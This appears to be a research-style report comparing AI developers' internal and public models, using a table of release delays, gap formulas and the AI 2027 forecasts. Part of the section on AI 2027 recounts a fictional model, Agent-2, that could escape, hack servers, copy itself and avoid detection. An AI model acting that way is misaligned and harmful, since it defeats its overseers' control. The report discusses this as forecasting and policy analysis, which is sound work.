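| Voice Engine | Late 2022 | Late 2023 | None by March 2025 | Over 2 years | OpenAI |
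| o3 | By 20 December 2024 | February 2025, in deep research | 16 April 2025 | About 4 months | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By July 2025 | None known | Unclear | Months | Acharya and Delaney |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None, but Fable 5 on 9 June | 15 weeks to Fable 5 | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unknown | 9 June 2026 (Mythos 5) | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | Unknown | Anthropic's system card |
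| Anthropic's Model 2 | By 15 July 2026 | None known | No plans in August | 20 weeks by early December, if still unreleased | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Within days | About 5 weeks | Axios |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | By 1 September 2026 | Unclear | 17 November, if it became GPT-6.2 | 11 weeks or more | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | By 23 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 (Mythos 5.2) | 9 November 2026 (Fable 5.2) | About 7 weeks | METR |
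| Gemini 4 | Unknown | Unclear | By 2 December 2026 | Probably under 3 months | Axios, Radar Digital |

The Gemini figure is a guess. Google was still training Gemini 4 in early September and had released a version to the public by 2 December, so the delay was under three months if Google's staff began serious work with the model only after training ended.

### Turning a delay into a gap

The capability gap depends on how much progress a developer makes during the delay. On average it is roughly

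*G* = *D* × *P* × *M*

where

- *G* is the gap between the best internal model and the best public one;
- *D* is the release delay in months;
- *P* is how much models would improve in a month without AI help;
- *M* is the research multiplier.

If a developer waits four months to release a model and AI makes its research three times as fast, the gap between its internal and public models equals 12 months of ordinary progress, rather than the four it would be without AI help. To keep the gap at four months, the developer would have to cut its delay to a third, or about six weeks.

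The formula gives the average gap, because capability jumps with each new model. Suppose a developer finishes a model every six months, each 12 points better than the last on some index, and releases it after two months. The gap is 12 points for two months out of every six and zero for the other four, which averages 4 points. The formula gives the same result for a two-month delay at 2 points a month. An outsider who checked in only one month could easily conclude that the company was hiding a great deal or nothing, depending on the month.

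The gap can be estimated in points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch found that the best open-weight models' four-month lag was worth 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests a pace of 2 points a month. But this pace already includes whatever help AI gave researchers, so multiplying it by 3 would count some of that help twice. If AI was making research 1.5 times as fast, the pace without it would have been about 1.3 points a month, and four months at a multiplier of 3 would produce a gap of 16 points rather than 24. The pace is also uncertain, since OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which is only about 1 point a month.

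For delays in 2026, the simplest estimate uses the observed pace of 2 points a month and leaves out the multiplier. At that pace, the 15 weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 come to about 7 points, Astra's five weeks to a little over 2, and the seven weeks for Mythos 5.2 to about 3. The figure for Mythos Preview is probably too low, because Mowshowitz thinks the model improved on Claude Opus 4.6 by as much as several ordinary releases would.

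The gap during the 15-week delay after Mythos Preview may have been no larger than GPT-4's. AI did little to speed up AI research in 2022, so GPT-4's seven-month delay amounted to about seven months of ordinary progress. The 15-week delay would match that only if AI was doubling the pace of research, and in June Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 put the acceleration "well short" of a doubling.

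### How the gap varies by task

A model can be public for some work and internal or restricted for other work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level abilities more widely. For most work, the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was close to zero on the day of release. For tasks that Fable 5's filters blocked, customers without special access still had nothing better than Opus 4.8.

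In Anthropic's test of speeding up the training of a small AI model, Mythos 5 achieved an average speedup of about 70x, compared with about 33x for Opus 4.8. These averages somewhat exaggerate the difference in ability, because Opus 4.8 often stopped after one round of improvements even though its best attempts were much better.

A general index can also fail to measure the abilities that make a model worth keeping, as it did with Model 2. Mythos 5 scored higher than the older Mythos Preview on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, but lower on the test of substituting for the company's researchers (50.3% compared with 54.8%). A developer could therefore release a model that is better overall and still have an older one that its researchers would rather use.

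Differences on the index are also small compared with the measurement uncertainty. Anthropic's system card gives Mythos 5 a score of 161.3 on its index (95% range 157.3 to 165.4) and Mythos Preview a score of 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8), so the two ranges overlap. Model 2 led Mythos 5 by 1.5 points, less than the 2.4-point gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

Anthropic discovered that earlier runs of the training test had used different types of processor, which affected the results. When it reran the test on a single type, Mythos Preview's speedup rose from about 42x to 61x. This correction reduces Mythos 5's lead over Mythos Preview from 64% to 14%.

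### Problems with the dates

The record includes only disclosed models. Stix and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 AI experts, as saying that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments." Toner and colleagues found that evidence on how far companies have automated their research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Anthropic withholds some of its measures of research speed for competitive reasons. If companies mostly disclose unusual cases, the table will overrepresent them.

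It is also unclear what counts as first use. On 24 February Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview. The system card for Fable 5 draws examples from 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. Measuring the delay from the nearly final version would make it look shorter, though staff may already have been doing useful work with earlier ones. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 also differed from the one it had tested in December.

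The date of limited release can be just as unclear. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's partners on 7 April, but *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* cites evidence that the partners had access well before then. The six weeks between the model's first internal use and its announcement therefore overstate how long only Anthropic had access.

An unfinished model can look like one that a company is withholding. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model was still in training when the company announced the proof, so even if it became GPT-6.2, only the later part of the 11 weeks before that release could count as withholding. Model 2 was an exploratory version, so it had no planned launch to delay. Keeping a model internal also adds almost nothing to the gap if it is like Model 1, another internal model in the same risk report. Mowshowitz notes that the report describes Model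 1 as about as good as Mythos 5, and that Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely even inside the company.

The reason for a delay may be unclear even when the dates are known. Mythos Preview was dangerous in the wrong hands, Anthropic was short of chips, and its researchers had a use for the model. Any of these could explain part of the 15-week delay. By June, the company seems to have wanted a shorter wait. According to the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic prioritized the strength and coverage of its filters "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and left making them more precise until after the launch.

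### Delays that the government imposed

Most of the known time that general customers spent waiting in 2026 came before the government imposed export controls in June. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 127 days later. General customers had a model of that class for three of those days, before the controls began. The controls account for about 18 of the other 124 days, or 15%.

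The White House's earlier request not to widen access to Mythos Preview probably did not delay the model's general release, because Anthropic was still building the safeguards it thought it needed when the request came. The government could not have asked much earlier, because it had only recently learned of the model. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, says Anthropic's staff had Mythos for about a month before the US government knew about it.

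The two-week wait for GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a delay imposed by officials. Officials acted on both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 when the models were at or near release, so their effect is fairly easy to separate from the developer's own delay.

No order required OpenAI to slow Astra, so the delay was the company's choice, though OpenAI had seen the government switch off a rival's model in June and had good reason to be careful. It will be harder to tell whether a delay is the developer's choice for later models, because a government review can run during a delay that the developer had already planned.

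### Whether delays are getting longer

Delays before release have probably become shorter for models that developers meant to sell. The delay was about seven months for GPT-4 and about four for o3, while known delays for comparable models in 2026 range from about five to 15 weeks. The time between limited and general release also fell, from nine weeks for Mythos-class models in spring to a few days for Astra.

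But the range has widened. OpenAI began selling Astra about five weeks after first describing it, while Anthropic's staff were heavily using a model that the company had no plans to sell. Mowshowitz described Mythos Preview as the first model since GPT-2, in 2019, that its developer initially kept from the public altogether.

This comparison is rough because it measures GPT-4's delay from the end of training but Astra's from when OpenAI announced the model's first results. If OpenAI's staff had already been using Astra for a month by then, its delay was closer to nine weeks than five. That would still be much shorter than GPT-4's, so only a much larger error would reverse the trend.

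A more serious problem is that a list of released models makes recent delays look shorter than they are, because it leaves out models that are still unreleased. If a developer began using two models in September, released one in November and planned to keep the other internal until 2028, outsiders in December would know only about the delay of seven or eight weeks. The table partly avoids this problem by including Model 2, but Anthropic didn't have to reveal that Model 2 existed.

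### The dispute over the gap in 2026

The strongest claims of a wide gap come from the people who told Mills in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The proofs that internal models produced that autumn also suggest a wide gap, at least in mathematics.

The best evidence against a large gap is from earlier in the year, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to what all four confirmed were their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning. METR concluded that none was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May.

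This makes it very unlikely that any of the four had a model years ahead of the public ones, but it is much weaker evidence against a gap of a few months. METR assessed the companies' models in February and March but compared them with all models publicly documented by 19 May, so rivals had two or three months to catch up. The documented models also included Mythos Preview, which had a long system card but wasn't available to ordinary customers. Companies could also leave the exercise at any point without public notice, so a fifth developer with something to hide could have dropped out.

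Anthropic's account of Model 2 also suggests that the gap was modest in the summer. The company said in its August risk report that Model 2 was a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 but not a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. Mowshowitz still thought Model 2 was probably the best model in the world.

Developers were also releasing models quickly. OpenAI launched four frontier models between April and November, about ten weeks apart on average, and Anthropic released or updated its Fable models in June, September and November. Frequent launches keep the gap from lasting long if the company releases its best model each time, but the gap can still grow if it releases a weaker one.

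The insiders may well be right that the gap grew in the autumn. Some of them have presumably used the models, and the METR exercise and the August risk report came too early to contradict them. But "far more powerful" could describe models that are much better at mathematics and only slightly better at other work, and none of the published accounts quantifies the gap.

One way to test whether the gap was wider than ever before is to compare it with GPT-4's seven-month gap. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model was not GPT-6.2, and customers still had nothing as good on 5 December, OpenAI would have had the model to itself for just over three months. In that time, the company would have made less than five months of ordinary progress if AI made its research 1.5 times as fast, and a little over six months if AI made it twice as fast. AI would have to make research more than 2.2 times as fast for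 the gap to exceed GPT-4's. That is faster than Anthropic reported for its own research in August, but OpenAI may have been moving faster by the end of the year.

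## What scenarios and researchers forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually detailed forecast of how a developer's release decisions might change as AI takes over research. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to October 2027 and then splits into two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025, drawing on trends, expert feedback and about 25 tabletop exercises. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later, and they warned that events from 2027 onwards could easily run several times faster or slower than in the story.

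### What OpenBrain releases and what it keeps

| Model | Research multiplier | OpenBrain's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | 1.5 in early 2026, later 2 | Uses it internally from late 2025, releases it in early 2026 |
| Agent-1-mini | Not given | Releases it in late 2026 at a tenth of Agent-1's cost |
| Agent-2 | 3 in January 2027 | Keeps it internal |
| Agent-3 | 4 in March 2027, 10 by June | Keeps it internal, though allied governments get limited access in August |
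| Agent-3-mini | Not given | Releases it in July 2027 at a tenth of Agent-3's cost |
| Agent-4 | 50 in September 2027 | Keeps it internal |

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 only after several public models, including an open-weight one, have matched its previous product. The scenario assumes that a company with a lead of three to nine months can wait for its rivals without losing many customers. OpenBrain then pulls ahead again with the cheaper Agent-1-mini, so the scenario also assumes that plenty of customers care more about price than about having the best model. OpenBrain still spends more on compute in 2026 ($40 billion) than it earns ($35 billion), so investors must be willing to cover the difference.

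In January 2027, OpenBrain changes its policy and decides not to release Agent-2. Its safety team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites these dangers as its reason, but AI 2027 puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision and adds that the company really wants to focus on its own research. The decision makes sense for OpenBrain because Agent-2 triples the pace of that research and Agent-1 is still good enough to sell. OpenBrain also needs the government's tolerance, so it shows Agent-2 to officials, who are almost the only people able to stop the company.

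OpenBrain's actions in July suggest that danger was not its main concern. Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini a week before launch and find that, after extra training on public data, it could help amateurs design a biological weapon. OpenBrain releases it anyway. The company has a partial defence, since users can't easily get around the model's safeguards while it runs on OpenBrain's own servers. But OpenBrain releases the model in July because other American companies have released models nearly as good as the one it had in January.

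China steals Agent-2's weights in February, so withholding the model doesn't keep it from the rival OpenBrain fears most. Customers and American competitors go without it for six months, while the capability gap grows much wider. *AI 2027* estimates that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more compute, and its multiplier covers only the algorithms. If each multiplier in the table holds until the next one, OpenBrain makes 28 months' worth of algorithmic progress between January and July. Compute keeps growing at its normal rate, so overall progress comes to about 17 months' worth. By comparison, GPT-4's seven-month delay amounted to about seven months of progress.

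### The 2025 and 2026 chapters against events

AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads with others who wrote *AI 2027*, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February 2026. It concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace forecast in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, reaching about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

It did not grade the release decisions, but it corrected the gap between the leading American companies to zero to two months, from three to nine. This matters a lot for release decisions, because a company that waits for its rivals to catch up before releasing anything can't wait long if they are only two months behind. One reader, who admitted to speculating, commented that customers seemed to be getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' staff. The America First Policy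 Institute estimated that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. That is close to the story, in which OpenBrain finishes Agent-1 in late 2025 and releases it early the next year.

The closest real parallel to Agent-2 came in late April 2026, nine months earlier than in the story. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), Anthropic was holding back Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI had chosen a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber. Both companies had just given classified briefings to congressional staff and were working to get federal agencies access to the models. The story's chapters for January and February 2027 also include a dangerous model, a restricted release and early talks with the government.

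Anthropic was less secretive than OpenBrain, the fictional developer in AI 2027, which hides what Agent-2 can do from nearly everyone. Anthropic described Mythos Preview in public, shared it with partners and was selling a similar model nine weeks later. It also estimated that AI was making its research less than twice as fast, a stage at which OpenBrain is still selling its best model. The events of 2026 therefore hardly test AI 2027's prediction that a developer will withhold a model once research triples in speed.

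In the story, OpenBrain waits for its rivals to catch up before releasing a model. Anthropic, however, released Fable 5 when it still expected to be at least six months ahead of many rivals. This is moderately good evidence against the story's rule, but it isn't conclusive, because a single close competitor is enough to take customers away and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 a month later. Anthropic's Model 2 fits the story better, though it was only about a month ahead.

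Developers also had more to lose by withholding their best models than they do in the story. AI Futures Project summarised its forecast for the leading company in 2026 as $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, but its share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion. It therefore depended more on its customers than OpenBrain did, and investors placed a lower value on its future.

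### How the authors revised their dates

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, moved his forecast by a similar amount.

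The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), came in August 2026 and estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. It described the early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, as very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter, in which China merges its AI projects, as mostly inaccurate.

They also introduced a simple way to date the automated coder. It starts from the coding uplift *U*, which is how many times faster a company's engineers work with AI than without it, and assumes that *U* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. The time left is then

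*T* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>[(*U*<sub>target</sub> − 1) / (*U*<sub>now</sub> − 1)]

where *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The uplift then needs to double a little over four times, which takes 21 months and gives a date of about May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study's findings, as roughly the lowest plausible value. With that value, the same formula gives spring 2030. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is at the other extreme and is probably too high.

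Kokotajlo became more confident when forecasts based on coding uplift, revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete all gave similar dates. That agreement is some evidence for the dates, but the forecasters acknowledged that they could have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Halstead was more cautious, putting the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

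These revisions forecast when AI will be able to do the work, not what companies will sell, and they assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Applying the revised pace (70% to 90% of the original) to the story's release decisions gives a rough timeline for withholding models. A developer would start withholding its equivalent of Agent-2 between March and October 2027, and customers would get the equivalent of Agent-3-mini between October 2027 and June 2028.

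In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues reached a similar date by extrapolating from the length of research tasks that AI can complete. They tentatively suggest that AI will automate AI research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so people who help run the leading developers take this possibility seriously. Chan and colleagues also point out that companies use the relevant systems internally first and could automate a great deal of research without outsiders noticing. They don't predict how long companies would then wait to sell those systems.

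### Forecasters who expect commerce to matter more

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, worked with the AI 2027 team on its timelines but predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the team expected. One reason it gave was that "Commercial Success May Trump the Race to AGI", and it noted that OpenAI had been talking more about consumer revenue. It also expected research bottlenecks and government intervention to slow progress.

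This forecast is about speed, but it also implies that a company that cares more about revenue than about automating research will give customers its best models and a large share of its chips. OpenAI's compute did shift toward serving customers in 2025. A year after the disagreement, though, FutureSearch wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked scarily close to what had happened.

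In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed a researcher at a frontier developer who made a more direct case for selling. The researcher saw "vast incentives" for AI companies to "trade with the rest of the world", because they know far less about every other field than about AI. On this view, even a model that can automate AI research is worth selling.

That argument works best if a model that is good at AI research is also good at other work, and Toner and colleagues found that experts disagree about this. Some participants in their workshop thought the abilities would carry over almost automatically. Others expected companies to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. In that case, an automated AI researcher could be extremely valuable to its developer but of limited use to a customer such as a hospital, so the developer would lose few sales by keeping it. If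 the abilities do carry over easily, the same model could do expensive work across the economy, and withholding it would mean giving up far more revenue.

### Whether a company could hide the acceleration

A developer could go further than OpenBrain and hide that its research had sped up. It might fear that competitors would work harder, that spies would target its models or that its government would take control of the project. The company would still sell weaker models to pay its bills, and customers might notice nothing unusual.

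AI labour would make it easier to keep a major advance secret. Today hundreds of people need to know about one, and any of them can talk to a journalist or join a rival. If a few researchers could direct thousands of AI agents, far fewer people would need to know. The company could also record everything the agents did and erase their memory. An employee who spoke out might struggle to convince anyone, because the public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI.

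Money is one obstacle to keeping the best models internal, because a company that does so has to raise funds on the strength of its weaker products. Outsiders can also see new data centres in satellite images, although they can't see whether the chips inside are serving customers or running experiments. And if progress is gradual, several companies are likely to speed up at about the same time, so each would gain less by keeping its best models secret.

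In 2026 companies did not behave as if they wanted this kind of secrecy. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 without having to, OpenAI announced mathematical results from a model it was still training, and employees of both companies talked to reporters about unreleased models. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had expected this, saying that leaks and a culture of boasting make it harder to keep AI abilities inside a company. Toner and colleagues still take seriously a scenario in which research accelerates enormously inside AI companies and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems start to operate outside those companies.

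### What 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers what companies would do with models that can speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four had previously. Most of the others were academics.

Twenty gave a clear answer about release. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave answers in between, including three who thought it would vary by company. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 expected advanced coding or research systems to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. This prediction is looser because a model can be reserved for a government without staying inside the company, and a company can reserve more of its systems each year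 while still selling some of them.

| Reason to keep models internal | Interviews | Reason to release them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | 12 | Financial pressure | 10 |
| Limited compute | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and avoiding the spread of capabilities | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Greater value in outside hands | 4 |
| | | Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

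The counts measure how many researchers thought of each reason, not how much weight they gave it. The researchers who gave government intervention as a reason for release expected officials to stop companies from keeping these models to themselves. "The US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them," one said. In June 2026 the government did intervene, but to restrict releases. It could still act as the researchers expected if a company kept a much more powerful model to itself.

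The sample is too small and too unusual to show what AI researchers in general believe. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts and recommendations, and another seven had written papers on closely related subjects. People who agree to be interviewed about automated AI research have probably thought about it more than their colleagues. Even 20 answers from a random sample would leave a margin of error of about 22 percentage points around the figure of one half.

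The authors had Claude, Anthropic's model, read the transcripts and sort people by whether they expected internal use, public release or something in between. One author identified the reasons alone, with no second person's coding for comparison. Another reader might well have classified some of the six intermediate answers differently, and moving two or three would noticeably change the split.

The question also covered a very broad class of models, which the interviewers defined as systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". By late 2026 developers were selling models that clearly met this definition, since they wrote most of the developers' own code. Read literally, the prediction that developers would keep such models for internal use has already failed. But most of the people who made it were probably imagining something closer to a full replacement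 for a researcher, and companies have not yet had to decide whether to release one.

A professor from China told the interviewers that Chinese AI companies mainly want to make money from AI and don't think much about an intelligence explosion. If that is still true, Chinese developers might keep selling or publishing their best models after American developers had stopped, which would make it harder for the American companies to withhold theirs.

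### Why the Georgetown workshop found no agreement

Toner and colleagues' January 2026 report describes a workshop held in July 2025, a month before these interviews. They found that arguments about the future of AI research often went wrong because people had different ideas of how automation works. They describe four such ideas, each with different implications for model release.

In one scenario, AI does a growing share of AI research and each improvement speeds up the next, until progress is hundreds of times faster. A developer that expected this would have little interest in this year's sales. In another, AI also takes over more of the research, but new ideas become so hard to find that its abilities level off early. Rivals would then catch up, and a developer that had withheld its model would have lost sales for a brief advantage.

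The third follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about tasks that only partly speed up. If AI does a share *s* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the research multiplier can't exceed

*M*<sub>max</sub> = 1 / (1 − *s*)

If AI does 80% of the work, research can go at most five times as fast, however good the model becomes. Exclusive use of a model that reaches this limit is still valuable, but a better model speeds up research further only if it can do some of the remaining 20%. In the fourth picture, research keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Progress may be very fast, but a rival that rents the model still needs excellent researchers, so the developer loses less of its lead by selling access.

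More evidence may not settle which forecast is right before it matters, because each side can explain away results that seem to contradict it. People who expect fast progress can blame an AI's failure at a task on poor software tools that companies will soon fix, while people who expect slow progress can attribute a success to the task being unusually easy to define and check.

Toner and colleagues nonetheless list the gap between internal and public models as a sign worth tracking. They reason that the more a company relies on automated research to compete, the longer it may keep its best model to itself. They would also track whether companies stop hiring junior engineers and how they divide spending among staff, AI agents and experiments. These signs would appear later than changes in AI ability, but they reflect what companies actually do.

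### What would prove the forecasts wrong

| Forecast | What would count against it | When |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: a developer withholds a model that triples the pace of research | A leading developer sells such a model soon after it starts using it | March to October 2027, at the revised pace |
| *AI 2027*: the developer sells a smaller version once rivals get close | It sells the full model, or sells nothing new after rivals catch up | October 2027 to June 2028, at the revised pace |
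| Chan and colleagues: AI automates research projects lasting months | The best agents still need people to take over during such projects | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo: about even odds of an automated coder by spring 2028 | Developers still can't manage without human engineers | A miss in 2028 is weak evidence, a miss in 2030 much stronger |
| FutureSearch: superhuman coders take about three times as long | They arrive by the end of 2028 | End of 2028 |
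| Field and colleagues: half of those with a clear view expect internal use | Developers sell models that can replace their own researchers | No date |

The first forecast predicts both when a model will triple the pace of research and what its developer would do with it. If no model has done so by October 2027, the date was wrong, but the prediction about the developer's behaviour remains untested. That prediction fails if a developer has such a model and sells it within a few weeks, whatever the date.

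The forecast that developers will release their best models is harder to disprove than the forecast that they will withhold them. If a developer sold the kind of model OpenBrain kept, everyone would know at once. But outsiders might not learn of a withheld model for a year or more, and even if they knew about it, they might not know how much it was speeding up research.

OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 could provide a fairly clean test of whether developers will keep their best models internal, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. OpenBrain most resembles OpenAI, so if OpenAI succeeds and sells full access within two or three months, the scenario will have been a poor guide to its behavior. If customers get only a smaller version, and only after a rival has something similar, AI 2027 will have been right about the decision, even if its timing was a year early.
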